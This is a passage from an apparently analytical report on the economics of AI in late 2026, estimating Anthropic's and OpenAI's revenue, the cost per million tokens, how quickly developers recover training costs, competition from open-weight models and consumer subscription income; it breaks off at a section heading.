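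A run-rate is a less reliable guide to revenue for Anthropic than for a company that sells subscriptions. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a research firm that covers private companies, puts metered use at 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so one busy month can raise the run-rate a great deal. Customers who break Anthropic's usage policy or commercial terms also brought in an estimated 5–7% of revenue. If Anthropic cut them all off, its run-rate would fall by $4 billion to $6 billion.

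Much of Anthropic's revenue growth comes from existing customers. Its net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much as they did then. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months supplied 74% of revenue in that period, and the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of sales in the first nine months of 2026. A few large customers could therefore slow the company's growth by changing supplier.

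### What the other sellers add

Microsoft, Amazon and Google do not separate AI from the rest of their cloud business. A good part of the AI they sell is already in the figures above, because all three sell Claude through their clouds (Amazon through its Bedrock service) and Anthropic's sales include those purchases. Adding the clouds' AI sales would count those purchases twice.

Microsoft's remaining AI income from customers comes mainly from the assistants it builds into its own software. It sells some as separate licences and bundles others into a larger subscription.

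Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, but most chatbot users pay nothing. Google also puts Gemini into its search engine, office software, phones and browser. If better AI answers lead people to search more, Google earns the extra money from advertising. Some of this is real revenue from AI, but outsiders can't tell how much.

For AI applications, customers' payments are easy to identify, but the application companies' purchases from model developers are hard to trace. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, moved much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. The switch lowered Anthropic's sales and raised OpenAI's, but it didn't change what lawyers paid Spellbook.

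Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek offer open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The American company Fireworks, for example, sells access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 on machines in the United States. Its customers pay Fireworks, and Moonshot's own sales may not rise. The coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi model, and its users pay Cursor. Heavy use of Chinese models can therefore bring their developers only modest revenue, and some of what customers spend on these models is counted as American companies' sales.

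### A total without the double counting

The cleanest place to start is the two developers' published run-rates, $50 billion and $81 billion, leaving out everything that developers pay cloud companies.

OpenAI's own accounting omits $20 billion of partner sales. Including them makes the two developers' figures comparable and brings the total to $151 billion. OpenAI gave investors the $20 billion figure in September, but its run-rate has barely changed since then.

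The total should also include the money that application companies keep. In Exponential View's example, a user pays $100, of which the application company keeps $40 and the developer records $60. Neither developer publishes the share of its sales that goes to companies reselling AI inside their own products. If that share were a quarter, $38 billion of the $151 billion would correspond to $63 billion in user payments, and the total would rise by $25 billion.

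| Yearly rate, $ billion | Latest run-rates | Third-quarter bookings × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic as they report it | 131 | 108 |
| With OpenAI's partner sales in full | 151 | 124 |
| With application companies' share, if they buy a quarter | 176 | 145 |

The right-hand column assumes that partners sold the same share of OpenAI's total in the third quarter as they did in September. The table excludes Google's own AI income, Microsoft's assistants, applications that run on other models, and Chinese providers' sales. The best available estimate is therefore that customers were paying around $150 billion a year through the two leading developers in late 2026, plus an unknown amount to other companies.

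Data-centre owners receive only part of that. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. OpenAI's costs, excluding share-based pay, were about $20.9 billion. If half of that went on rented computing, the two companies together paid the owners about $20 billion in the quarter, or $80 billion a year. That is between a seventh and a fifth of the $390 billion to $560 billion that the equipment has to earn. The same equipment also serves Meta's advertising, Google's search engine and thousands of other cloud customers, and part of what companies bought in 2026 is not yet running, so the difference does not measure a shortfall.

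### Sales that investors pay for

In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so it relied heavily on investors' money. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, takes these figures from audited accounts that Ed Zitron, who writes the sceptical newsletter Where's Your Ed At, obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the costs, or close to $17 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing and one of its main investors. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers.

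Zitron concludes that much of the demand for AI data centres comes from a few loss-making developers spending their investors' money. OpenAI fits this description. Customers paid for 38% of its costs in 2025 and about 48% of its adjusted costs in the third quarter of 2026. The share is rising, but investors still cover more than half.

They support him much less on Anthropic. Its third-quarter sales were 1.72 times its spending on computing, and its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year. Mowshowitz points out that the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion, so it has used very little of their money. Anthropic reported a loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but $94 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. The charge reflects the increased value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares, now that the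 company's valuation has risen sharply.

Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders. Fortune (2026) valued Amazon's holding at $74.2 billion on paper. Anthropic has pledged to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years. Amazon invested a further $5 billion in the spring and agreed to put in up to $20 billion more. Even if Anthropic spent all of that new money with Amazon, it would cover at most a quarter of the pledge, and customers or other investors would have to pay for the rest.

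Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. This paper gain came from the price that new investors had paid for Anthropic's shares, and it doesn't measure how many customers bought AI through Amazon.

Venture capital can also inflate developers' sales when start-ups sell applications at a loss. Suppose a start-up sells a coding tool for $20 a month and pays a developer $30 a month for each user's tokens. The developer records $30 in sales, of which $20 came from the user and $10 from the start-up's investors. If a quarter of the two developers' sales came from such start-ups, the total in the table would fall from $151 billion to about $138 billion instead of rising to $176 billion. Some applications keep a margin and others sell at a loss, but the balance between them is unknown.

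### Contracts for future sales

Amazon, Microsoft and Google held $1.69 trillion in undelivered orders, known as their backlog, at the end of June 2026. Anthropic's filing shows that it has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company, according to Kahn. SpaceX's part is $1.25 billion a month through 2029 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), or roughly $49 billion from October 2026. That leaves about $340 billion for the three cloud companies, equal to a fifth of their backlog. OpenAI's share is probably similar. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog, or about $280 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI would then make up more than a third of the three companies' orders, even without OpenAI's contract with Amazon. The true share could be several points higher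 or lower because the dates don't match and Anthropic signed some of its deals after June.

At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had contracts for $13.8 billion of services it had not yet delivered. By the November filing, Anthropic had committed a total of $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, or about $65 for every dollar its customers had committed.

Anthropic's near-term bill is manageable. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027. Sales at October's rate would bring in $81 billion over that period, and the company has over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. It expects to incur $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, which leaves $381 billion for the 39 months after September 2027, or about $117 billion a year. To keep sales at 1.72 times computing costs, as in the third quarter, it would need sales of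 about $200 billion a year, two and a half times its October run-rate. A company that grew ninefold in ten months might well reach that level. The backlog is evidence that Anthropic expects to do so, but not that customers have agreed to pay.

### Is a shortage holding sales back?

Those who expect the revenue to arrive reply to Zitron that sales are real, are growing at a rate with few precedents and would be higher still if developers could get more machines. Sales are certainly growing. OpenAI and Anthropic together booked 48% more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, says Anthropic leads in selling to businesses, does so profitably and could become the first company worth $6 trillion. But Anthropic's third quarter was profitable only after adjustments. Its operating margin was 15% excluding share pay and a $2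 billion charge for matching employees' donations. With those costs included, it made an operating loss of $567 million.

In the same quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost it significantly more than capacity it had reserved years ahead. This suggests a shortage, because a company with idle machines would be unlikely to pay that premium.

Some of the shortage of computing capacity comes from demand for training, so paying customers were not necessarily waiting for all of the machines. Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, which is about a quarter of the roughly $8.9 billion that Sacra gives for its total computing and infrastructure costs in that period. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone. That is more than Sacra's total, so it probably includes other research costs,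 and the true ratio of research to customer spending is nearer three to one than four to one. Anthropic could serve more customers immediately by taking machines away from research, but that would delay its next model. Revenue from future models has to pay for the capacity used in training.

A shortage of computing also does not easily explain OpenAI's autumn. A seller with more orders than it can fill usually has no reason to cut prices, yet The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes part of the company's recovery to "aggressive price cuts". OpenAI's run-rate then stayed flat for two months. Anthropic cut prices too, and estimates that this reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third. The cuts do not prove that demand is weak, because cheaper computing can justify lower prices even during a shortage. But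 they suggest that in late 2026 rivals' prices limited the two companies' sales at least as much as the supply of chips did.

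## What providers must charge and what competition lets them charge

To avoid losing money, a provider must charge enough to cover the cost of running its models and developing new ones, but rivals' offers limit how much it can charge.

### What a million tokens cost

*Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (Kingsley, 2026) estimates the cost of tokens from a small data centre that holds 720 AI chips and draws one megawatt. Building and equipping it costs $51.8 million. Recovering that sum over four years at an 11% cost of capital takes $16.7 million a year, and electricity, staff, software and water add $2.4 million a year. The site sells about 12.3 trillion tokens a year, so a million tokens cost $1.56 to produce.

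| Part of the cost | Per million tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, networking and storage | $1.07 | 68.8% |
| Building, with its power and cooling | $0.29 | 18.5% |
| Electricity | $0.06 | 3.7% |
| Staff, software and water | $0.14 | 9.0% |
| Total | $1.56 | 100% |

The chip price is Kingsley's own estimate, and four years is a very short time to recover the cost of a building. If that cost were spread over 20 years, the total would fall to about $1.38, still mostly for chips.

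Nearly nine-tenths of the $1.56 pays for things the owner has already bought, which cost the same whether or not customers use them. Doubling the price of electricity would add 6 cents to the cost of a million tokens, while selling half as many tokens would nearly double the cost of each one.

No data centre sells everything its chips could produce. Kingsley's site sells 59.6% of it. Chips standing idle for lack of requests account for 15 points of the loss, and chips that the owner holds back for sudden bursts of demand account for another 10. The remaining 15 points go to maintenance, inefficient scheduling, and answers that arrive too late or fail quality checks. With the yearly bill fixed at $19.1 million, the share sold decides the cost:

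| Share of capacity sold | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 30% | $3.10 |
| 45% | $2.07 |
| 59.6% | $1.56 |
| 80% | $1.16 |
| 100% | $0.93 |

An owner with many customers can sell a larger share of its capacity, because they don't all need the machines at the same moment. If *n* customers' demands have a correlation of *ρ*, the idle and reserved shares shrink by a factor of √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*). With eight customers and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 0.62, so the site sells 66.9% of its capacity and a million tokens cost about $1.39. Adding more customers soon stops helping, because the factor can't fall below √*ρ*, or 0.55 here. Sharing the machines saves almost nothing if everyone's demand peaks during the same office hours.

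The cost also depends on how much text customers ask the model to read. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) sorted one peak hour of real traffic by the length of that text. About 70% of the requests were short and 10% were long. The machines could process 14 times as many short requests at once as long ones, and separating the groups halved the number of chips needed. When a provider mixes them, a few very long requests slow the others, and all users share the cost. Two companies with identical chips can therefore have very different costs per token.

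### Free users and heavy users

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing, so paying customers have to cover free users' computing too. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, estimate that in 2025 OpenAI spent around $4.5 billion on computing for paying users and around $4 billion on computing for free users. Its sales that year were about $13.1 billion. Of every $20 in sales, roughly $7 went on serving paying users and $6 on serving free users, which left $7 for research, salaries and everything else.

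ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users at the end of 2025, so the $4 billion comes to only about $5 a person per year. But the total cuts OpenAI's gross margin from about two-thirds to about one-third. Companies can also count this spending as marketing, which raises the gross margin without reducing the loss. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that one reported figure for OpenAI's marketing costs included computing for free users, since a free chatbot is the company's main form of advertising.

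Flat-rate plans lose money when too many subscribers are heavy users. If light users cost $3 a month and heavy users $45, a $20 plan breaks even when about 40% of subscribers are heavy. Agents can push a plan past that point quickly. Gartner expects agents to use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot, according to Research & Development World. A light user who hands the same tasks to an agent would then cost $15 to $90 a month.

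A developer can respond by raising the price, charging by the token, or limiting use. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha, describes Claude subscribers reaching their limits much sooner as demand outgrew Anthropic's computing capacity. Limits make most sense at busy times, when a subscriber running an agent can displace a customer who would have paid by the token. Running the same agent overnight on otherwise idle chips costs the developer little more than the electricity.

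### Recovering the cost of training

A developer pays serving costs on every request but pays for training once per model. To break even, it needs sales equal to the development cost divided by the margin left after serving, and it must make them before customers move to something better. If a model costs $10 billion to develop and the margin is 50%, the developer needs $20 billion of sales. That is $20 billion a year if the model leads for twelve months, or a yearly rate of $40 billion if it leads for six.

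| Margin after serving | Sales needed | Yearly rate, 12-month lead | Yearly rate, 6-month lead | Yearly rate, 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $33 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | $133 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| 85% | $12 billion | $12 billion | $24 billion | $47 billion |

Ten billion dollars is a realistic sum, close to what Anthropic spent on research in the first half of 2026. Most development spending goes to experiments rather than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, though OpenAI's total spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

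The table is too strict in one respect, because customers don't all leave as soon as a rival releases a better model, and developers keep selling older models at lower prices. The forecasting company FutureSearch had predicted that OpenAI's margins would stay above 50% through 2025. By FutureSearch's own measure they did, but only because sales shifted towards business contracts and cheaper older models. The newest models earned less than it had expected.

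### Does each model pay for itself?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that an AI company can lose money every year while every one of its models is profitable. Sam Altman of OpenAI has made a similar case. According to *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Amodei's simplified example has each model earning twice what it cost to train. Invented sums show how that can still produce losses:

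| Year | Earned by the current model, after serving costs | Spent training the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1 billion | –$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $5 billion | –$3 billion |
| 3 | $10 billion | $25 billion | –$15 billion |
| 4 | $50 billion | $25 billion | +$25 billion |

The company loses more each year until training costs stop growing, and then it makes a large profit. But the profit depends on the last and most expensive model selling as well as the earlier ones did. If the model trained in year 3 earned $15 billion instead of $50 billion, the company would never recover $10 billion of the model's cost.

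Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. In those four months OpenAI had sales of about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on computing for its users, leaving a gross profit of roughly $2 billion, a margin of around 30%. Staff, marketing and administration costs used up almost all of that profit, even before OpenAI paid Microsoft about a fifth of its sales under their partnership.

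In the four months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development, which a gross profit of $2 billion doesn't cover. At the same monthly rate of profit, OpenAI would have needed about ten months to earn that back, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the basic GPT-5 model within three. Even if the $4 billion had included nothing for free users, OpenAI's gross profit would have been at most $4 billion, still less than it spent on research and development.

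The $5 billion is the weakest part of the calculation. Sevilla and colleagues chose to start counting in April 2025, after OpenAI released an earlier model called o3, and they acknowledge that there is no clean way to divide research between models. Some of the work on GPT-5 will also have helped its successors. Assigning some of the spending to other models could shrink the loss, but more than half of the spending would have to be reassigned to eliminate the loss.

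Anthropic's accounts support Amodei much better. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion training models in 2025 and $2.7 billion serving customers, on sales of $4.5 billion. The $1.8 billion left after serving costs covered less than half of the training. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, sales grew fourteenfold to $16.3 billion, while the cost of serving customers rose 135% to $2.4 billion. The margin after serving costs rose from about 12% to 85%. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* treats the 85% figure as an answer to people who doubted that AI could be sold profitably.

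Anthropic therefore earned about $13.9 billion after serving costs in six months, more than three times what it spent on training in 2025. That just covers the 2025 training and the $9.7 billion of research in the same six months, which together come to $13.8 billion. But Anthropic also had to pay salespeople and its cloud partners' share of sales. The reported margin leaves out the partners' share, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*.

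A provider's sales per dollar of computing, including computing for research, can change quickly. Anthropic took in less than 70 cents per dollar spent on computing and infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully. The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) describes the expensive short-term computing behind the fall as partly a timing problem, because customers can arrive before the cheaper capacity reserved for them.

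Amodei's claim was probably false for GPT-5 and roughly true for Anthropic's models in early 2026. The difference comes mostly from the companies' margins. OpenAI kept about 30 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its users, including free ones, while Anthropic kept 85.

### How quickly rivals catch up

An 85% margin gives competitors a lot of room to undercut. The price of any fixed level of ability has fallen fast. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, on a general-knowledge test. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

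Prices for the top models have not fallen in the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million tokens of text it reads, and UncoverAlpha put the price of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at around five times that of the earlier Opus 4.6. To keep its income, a developer has to keep releasing models good enough to sell at the top price.

That price is far above the cost of computing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* estimates the cost of reading text with a very large model, which uses a trillion parameters and about two trillion calculations per token. A current Nvidia chip does 10,000 trillion calculations a second. If it is busy 60% of the time and rents for $4.30 an hour, reading a million tokens costs about 40 cents. For a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token, the cost falls to between 2 and 6 cents, and DeepSeek charges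 43 cents. Writing text costs more than reading it, so these figures overstate the profit on a typical job, but they suggest that a buyer of Opus is paying mostly for quality that cheaper models lack.

Open-weight models limit how long that quality stays scarce. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that in December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own combined measure. The gap was much longer a few years ago. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after its release, but matched GPT-4o by December 2024, about seven months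 after its release.

Open models may be more than three or four months behind. *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong post, estimates the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private results are probably a better guide to how it will perform for customers.

With a three-month lead and a 50% margin, a model that cost $10 billion would need sales at a yearly rate of $80 billion to recover its cost, about as much as Anthropic's entire business in October 2026. With a ten-month lead it would need $24 billion. Which figure is closer depends on which tests reflect what customers care about.

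### When a worse model is the better buy

Customers don't need the best model for everything. On Amazon's own coding test, its Ergo model passed 65% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

Suppose Opus costs $1 per task and Ergo 10 cents. Including failures, the average task costs $1 plus 15% of the cost of a failure with Opus, and 10 cents plus 35% of that cost with Ergo. Opus is therefore cheaper when a failure costs the buyer more than $4.50. A programmer who earns $60 an hour earns that in four and a half minutes, so Opus is usually cheaper for work that someone has to check and repair by hand.

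If software can detect the failures, the answer reverses. A company can send every task to Ergo first and pass only the 35% that fail on to Opus. That costs an average of 45 cents a task instead of $1, and Anthropic loses almost two-thirds of the tasks. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, predicts that open models will gain most in this kind of repetitive, automated work.

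In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees reported that American start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. The chairs regard the trend as a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would protect American developers from Chinese price competition in that part of the market, but American open-weight models such as Ergo could still undercut them there.

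### Why rivalry passes the gains to customers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can sell the same model. None of them has to recover the cost of training it, and customers have no reason to pay one seller more than another for identical answers. The price then tends towards the cost of running the machines plus a normal return, which is $1.56 in Kingsley's example.

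Prices can also go lower. Of the $1.56, only about 20 cents pays for electricity, staff and other running costs. An owner with idle chips is better off selling at 50 cents than not selling, because the chips cost the same either way. If the industry builds too many data centres, prices could therefore stay below full cost until demand grows or the chips wear out, which could take years and would benefit customers at investors' expense.

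Developers of closed models face the same pressure less directly. If two developers have equally good models and both keep 85% of each sale, either can gain by charging a little less and taking the other's customers. St. Amant and colleagues consider it undeniable that prices for any given level of ability are falling, and conclude that providers must cut their costs at least as fast to keep the same return on their machines. Anthropic's prospectus lists being forced to cut token prices as a risk to its business.

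A lead in quality is a provider's best protection against price competition. Interconnects argues that closed developers could dominate in work where they can train their models directly on feedback from their own users, which publishers of downloadable models mostly don't see. But Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter suggests that a small lead gives little lasting protection. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on customers' dislike of several Opus releases and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

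Switching costs protect prices less in AI than in most business software. Moving to another developer's model can take little more than sending requests to a different company and adjusting the instructions. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been persuading large customers to sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with minimum payments. In return it offers them lower token prices, giving up some of its margin to keep them. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that models which keep learning from a customer's work could make leaving much harder.

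Scarce capacity also supports prices, because a rival with no free machines can't take anyone's customers. This protection is temporary, and the shortage may ease faster than the number of chips suggests. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

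Finally, few companies can afford to develop leading models. Sevilla and colleagues point out that markets with a handful of sellers are often very profitable because customers have few alternatives. Open-weight models weaken this argument as long as their developers can afford to give them away. Amazon can afford to give away Ergo because it earns money from the computing that customers use to run it.

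### Whether lower prices bring in more money

A developer that halves its price increases its revenue if customers then use more than twice as many tokens. Economists measure how strongly use responds to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price. Revenue rises after a price cut when the elasticity is above one and falls when it is below one. If the elasticity *e* stays constant, a price cut multiplies revenue by (new price / old price)^(1 − *e*).

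A 90% price cut would leave revenue at about a third of its old level if the elasticity of demand were 0.5, and would triple it if the elasticity were 1.5. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and colleagues, 2025) estimated short-run elasticities just above one for AI models. At 1.1, a 90% price cut would increase use almost 13-fold but revenue by only 26%, so the cut would pay only if the provider's cost per token had also fallen by about 90%.

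Gartner projects that running a trillion-parameter model will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, according to Research & Development World, and costs may well fall that far. Gartner also expects providers to keep much of the saving, but that assumes weak competition. When several providers get the same cheaper chips, competition usually forces them to pass the saving on to customers through lower prices.

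Long-run elasticity is probably higher than the short-run estimates, because companies need time to find new uses and build software around them. Agents are the main example so far. If the price of a token falls by 90% and an agent uses 30 times as many tokens as a chatbot, the customer pays three times as much per task. The provider earns more only if the agent's work is worth three times as much to the customer. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes thinks Anthropic can increase its revenue despite falling prices if use of Claude grows faster than the price per token declines. That follows from arithmetic, but whether use will grow that fast is uncertain.

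Anthropic's growth doesn't by itself show that demand is highly elastic, because its models also became much better over the same period, which would have attracted more use even at unchanged prices. Some of that use may not last, either. Research & Development World describes "tokenmaxxing", a fashion for measuring success by the number of tokens used, which probably raised Anthropic's sales and which critics now consider over.

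A profitable seller also needs a demand elasticity above one to maintain its gross profit when it cuts prices. If a developer with an 85% margin cuts its price by 30%, its gross profit on tokens that used to sell for a dollar falls from 85 cents to 55. It then has to sell 55% more tokens to earn the same gross profit, but only 43% more to earn the same revenue.

### How much of the value innovators keep

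In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators across the American economy kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices. An innovator initially kept around 7% of the gain, but competition eroded those profits by about 20% a year.

If AI were worth $5 trillion a year to its users, Nordhaus's 2.2% would be $110 billion. That figure would be profit beyond a normal return on investment, not revenue. A data-centre owner who recovers the full cost of the machines plus a 10% return has captured none of the value in Nordhaus's sense. The estimate counts against expecting AI developers to become enormously profitable, but it doesn't imply that customers will pay too little to cover the cost of the machines.

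AI could be better for innovators than the average invention was, because developers sell a service and charge for each use, while many inventors sold a product that buyers could study and copy. Training costs also keep out most would-be competitors. But open-weight models now catch up with the leaders in three to ten months, whereas an innovator's extra profit takes about three years to halve if it shrinks by 20% a year. A developer therefore has much less time to earn its extra profit, and must then spend billions on a new model to earn it again.

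Data-centre owners are less exposed to this than the developers. A customer who leaves Claude for Kimi still needs chips to run Kimi, so the owner may hardly notice. But the owner loses if the cheaper model needs far less computing for the same work and customers don't find enough new uses for the freed machines.

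## Consumers: subscriptions and advertising

A chatbot company can charge its users, sell advertisers access to them, or do both. Its yearly revenue from consumers is:

users × share who pay × monthly price × 12 + users × yearly advertising revenue per user

One billion users, 5% of them paying $20 a month, would bring in $12 billion a year without advertising (50 million × $240). Even if data-centre owners received all of it, this would cover only 2–3% of the $390 billion to $560 billion a year that AI equipment bought through 2026 has to earn.

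### Subscribers in December 2026

ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). About one user in twelve therefore pays. In July 2025, about 35 million users paid, or one in twenty, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025).

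The number of subscribers has grown by about 70% since February 2026. OpenAI reported more than 50 million that month, about half the new total, but that figure left out business plans and the new one includes them. Search Engine Land gives more than 9 million paying business users for February, which brings the comparable total to about 59 million. User counts also differ in what they include. When OpenAI first announced a billion weekly users, it counted people who used any of its products, including the programming tool Codex, according to CTV News.

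OpenAI still charged $20 a month for its standard Plus plan in December, according to *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan* (Levytam, 2026). The cheaper Go plan costs $8 in the United States and 399 rupees, roughly $4.40, in India, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The revenue from 100 million subscribers depends heavily on which plan they choose:

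| If all 100 million paid for | Monthly price | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| Plus | $20 | $24 billion |
| Go, at the American price | $8 | $9.6 billion |
| Go, at the Indian price | $4.40 | $5.3 billion |

OpenAI doesn't publish how its subscribers are split between plans, but its total revenue allows a rough estimate. Businesses supply about half of its $50 billion run-rate, and subtracting roughly $2 billion of advertising leaves $23 billion from consumer subscriptions. Even if all 100 million subscribers were consumers, they would be paying an average of $19 a month. If a million of them have the Pro plan, which cost $200 a month in 2025, the others pay about $17 on average, which would put roughly three-quarters of them on Plus. The business share is a round number, so the average could be several dollars lower.

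### The move to cheaper plans

At the start of 2026 OpenAI had forecast a very different outcome, with Go reaching 112 million subscribers within the year and Plus shrinking by 80% to about 9 million, according to the technology news site The Information. In 2025 Plus had 44 million subscribers and Go had 3 million, according to Where's Your Ed At.

The 2025 subscribers to the two plans would pay about $10.8 billion over a full year at American prices. The forecast 121 million subscribers would pay $12.9 billion if everyone on Go paid $8 a month, and $8.9 billion if they all paid the roughly $5 that Go costs in countries such as India. OpenAI would therefore serve more than twice as many subscribers for between 18% less and 19% more money. It hoped to earn more overall by showing advertisements to Go subscribers.

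By December the switch had not happened on that scale. OpenAI had forecast 122 million consumer subscribers by the end of the year, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI forecasts $8 ChatGPT Go tier will drive consumer subscribers to 122M* (2026). If business plans still account for about 9 million of the 100 million, consumers make up around 90 million, a quarter fewer than forecast. The revenue figures also suggest most consumer subscribers stayed on Plus, which helps subscription income but leaves fewer paying users who see advertisements.

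Future subscribers will probably pay less on average. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's users are becoming more global, with only about 15% living in the United States. If a light user costs $3 a month to serve, OpenAI keeps $17 a month from an American on Plus and $1.40 from an Indian on Go, so it needs about twelve such Indian subscribers to replace one American. Another 100 million subscribers at the Indian price would add only $5.3 billion a year to sales.

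### Spreading the investment over people

Some analysts start from the investment and work out how many people would have to pay for it. In 2025 the asset manager PIMCO estimated how many users $200 billion of spending on servers could support. At $350,000 each, that is about 571,000 servers. PIMCO assumed that each server produces 2,000 tokens a second and is busy half the time, for a total of about 49 trillion tokens a day. It calculated that this could serve 4.9 billion monthly users with typical habits. If each user brought in $20 a month, the industry would earn about $1.2 trillion a year.

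PIMCO's estimate of how many users the servers could handle depends on how much each person uses AI. Average use works out to about 10,000 tokens, or 7,500 words, per person per day. Slight changes to the assumptions moved the estimate anywhere from 2 billion to 8 billion users. If every customer gave an agent one coding job of 4 million tokens a day, the same servers could handle only about 12 million people. The real number would be higher, because much of an agent's work is reading, which takes less computing than writing.

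The $1.2 trillion is also far more than the servers need to earn. At 27 to 39 cents a year for each dollar invested, $200 billion of servers requires $54 billion to $78 billion a year, or about a dollar a month from each of the 4.9 billion users. But if only one in twelve users paid $20 a month, revenue would be $98 billion a year, and if 30% of that reached the owners of the machines, as in Exponential View's example, they would get $29 billion, about half of the lower requirement. PIMCO didn't expect people alone to fill this capacity either, and went on to compare the $1.2 trillion with the income of American workers.

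JPMorgan estimated in 2025 that the AI industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue to earn a 10% return on its expected investments through 2030. That equals $34.72 a month from every iPhone user or $180 a month from every Netflix subscriber, according to OODA Loop's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. The iPhone figure roughly matches a base of about 1.5 billion users. *How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026), written for JPMorgan's asset management arm, repeats the iPhone estimate, rounded to $35. It says this may be feasible but is a high bar that assumes "sustained, broad-based adoption".

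If only one iPhone user in twelve paid, each would have to pay about $417 a month. That is far more than any mass-market subscription costs, so consumers paying today's prices can't support the investment alone. The calculation is illustrative and leaves out businesses, advertisers and people with other phones.

### What AI is worth to its users

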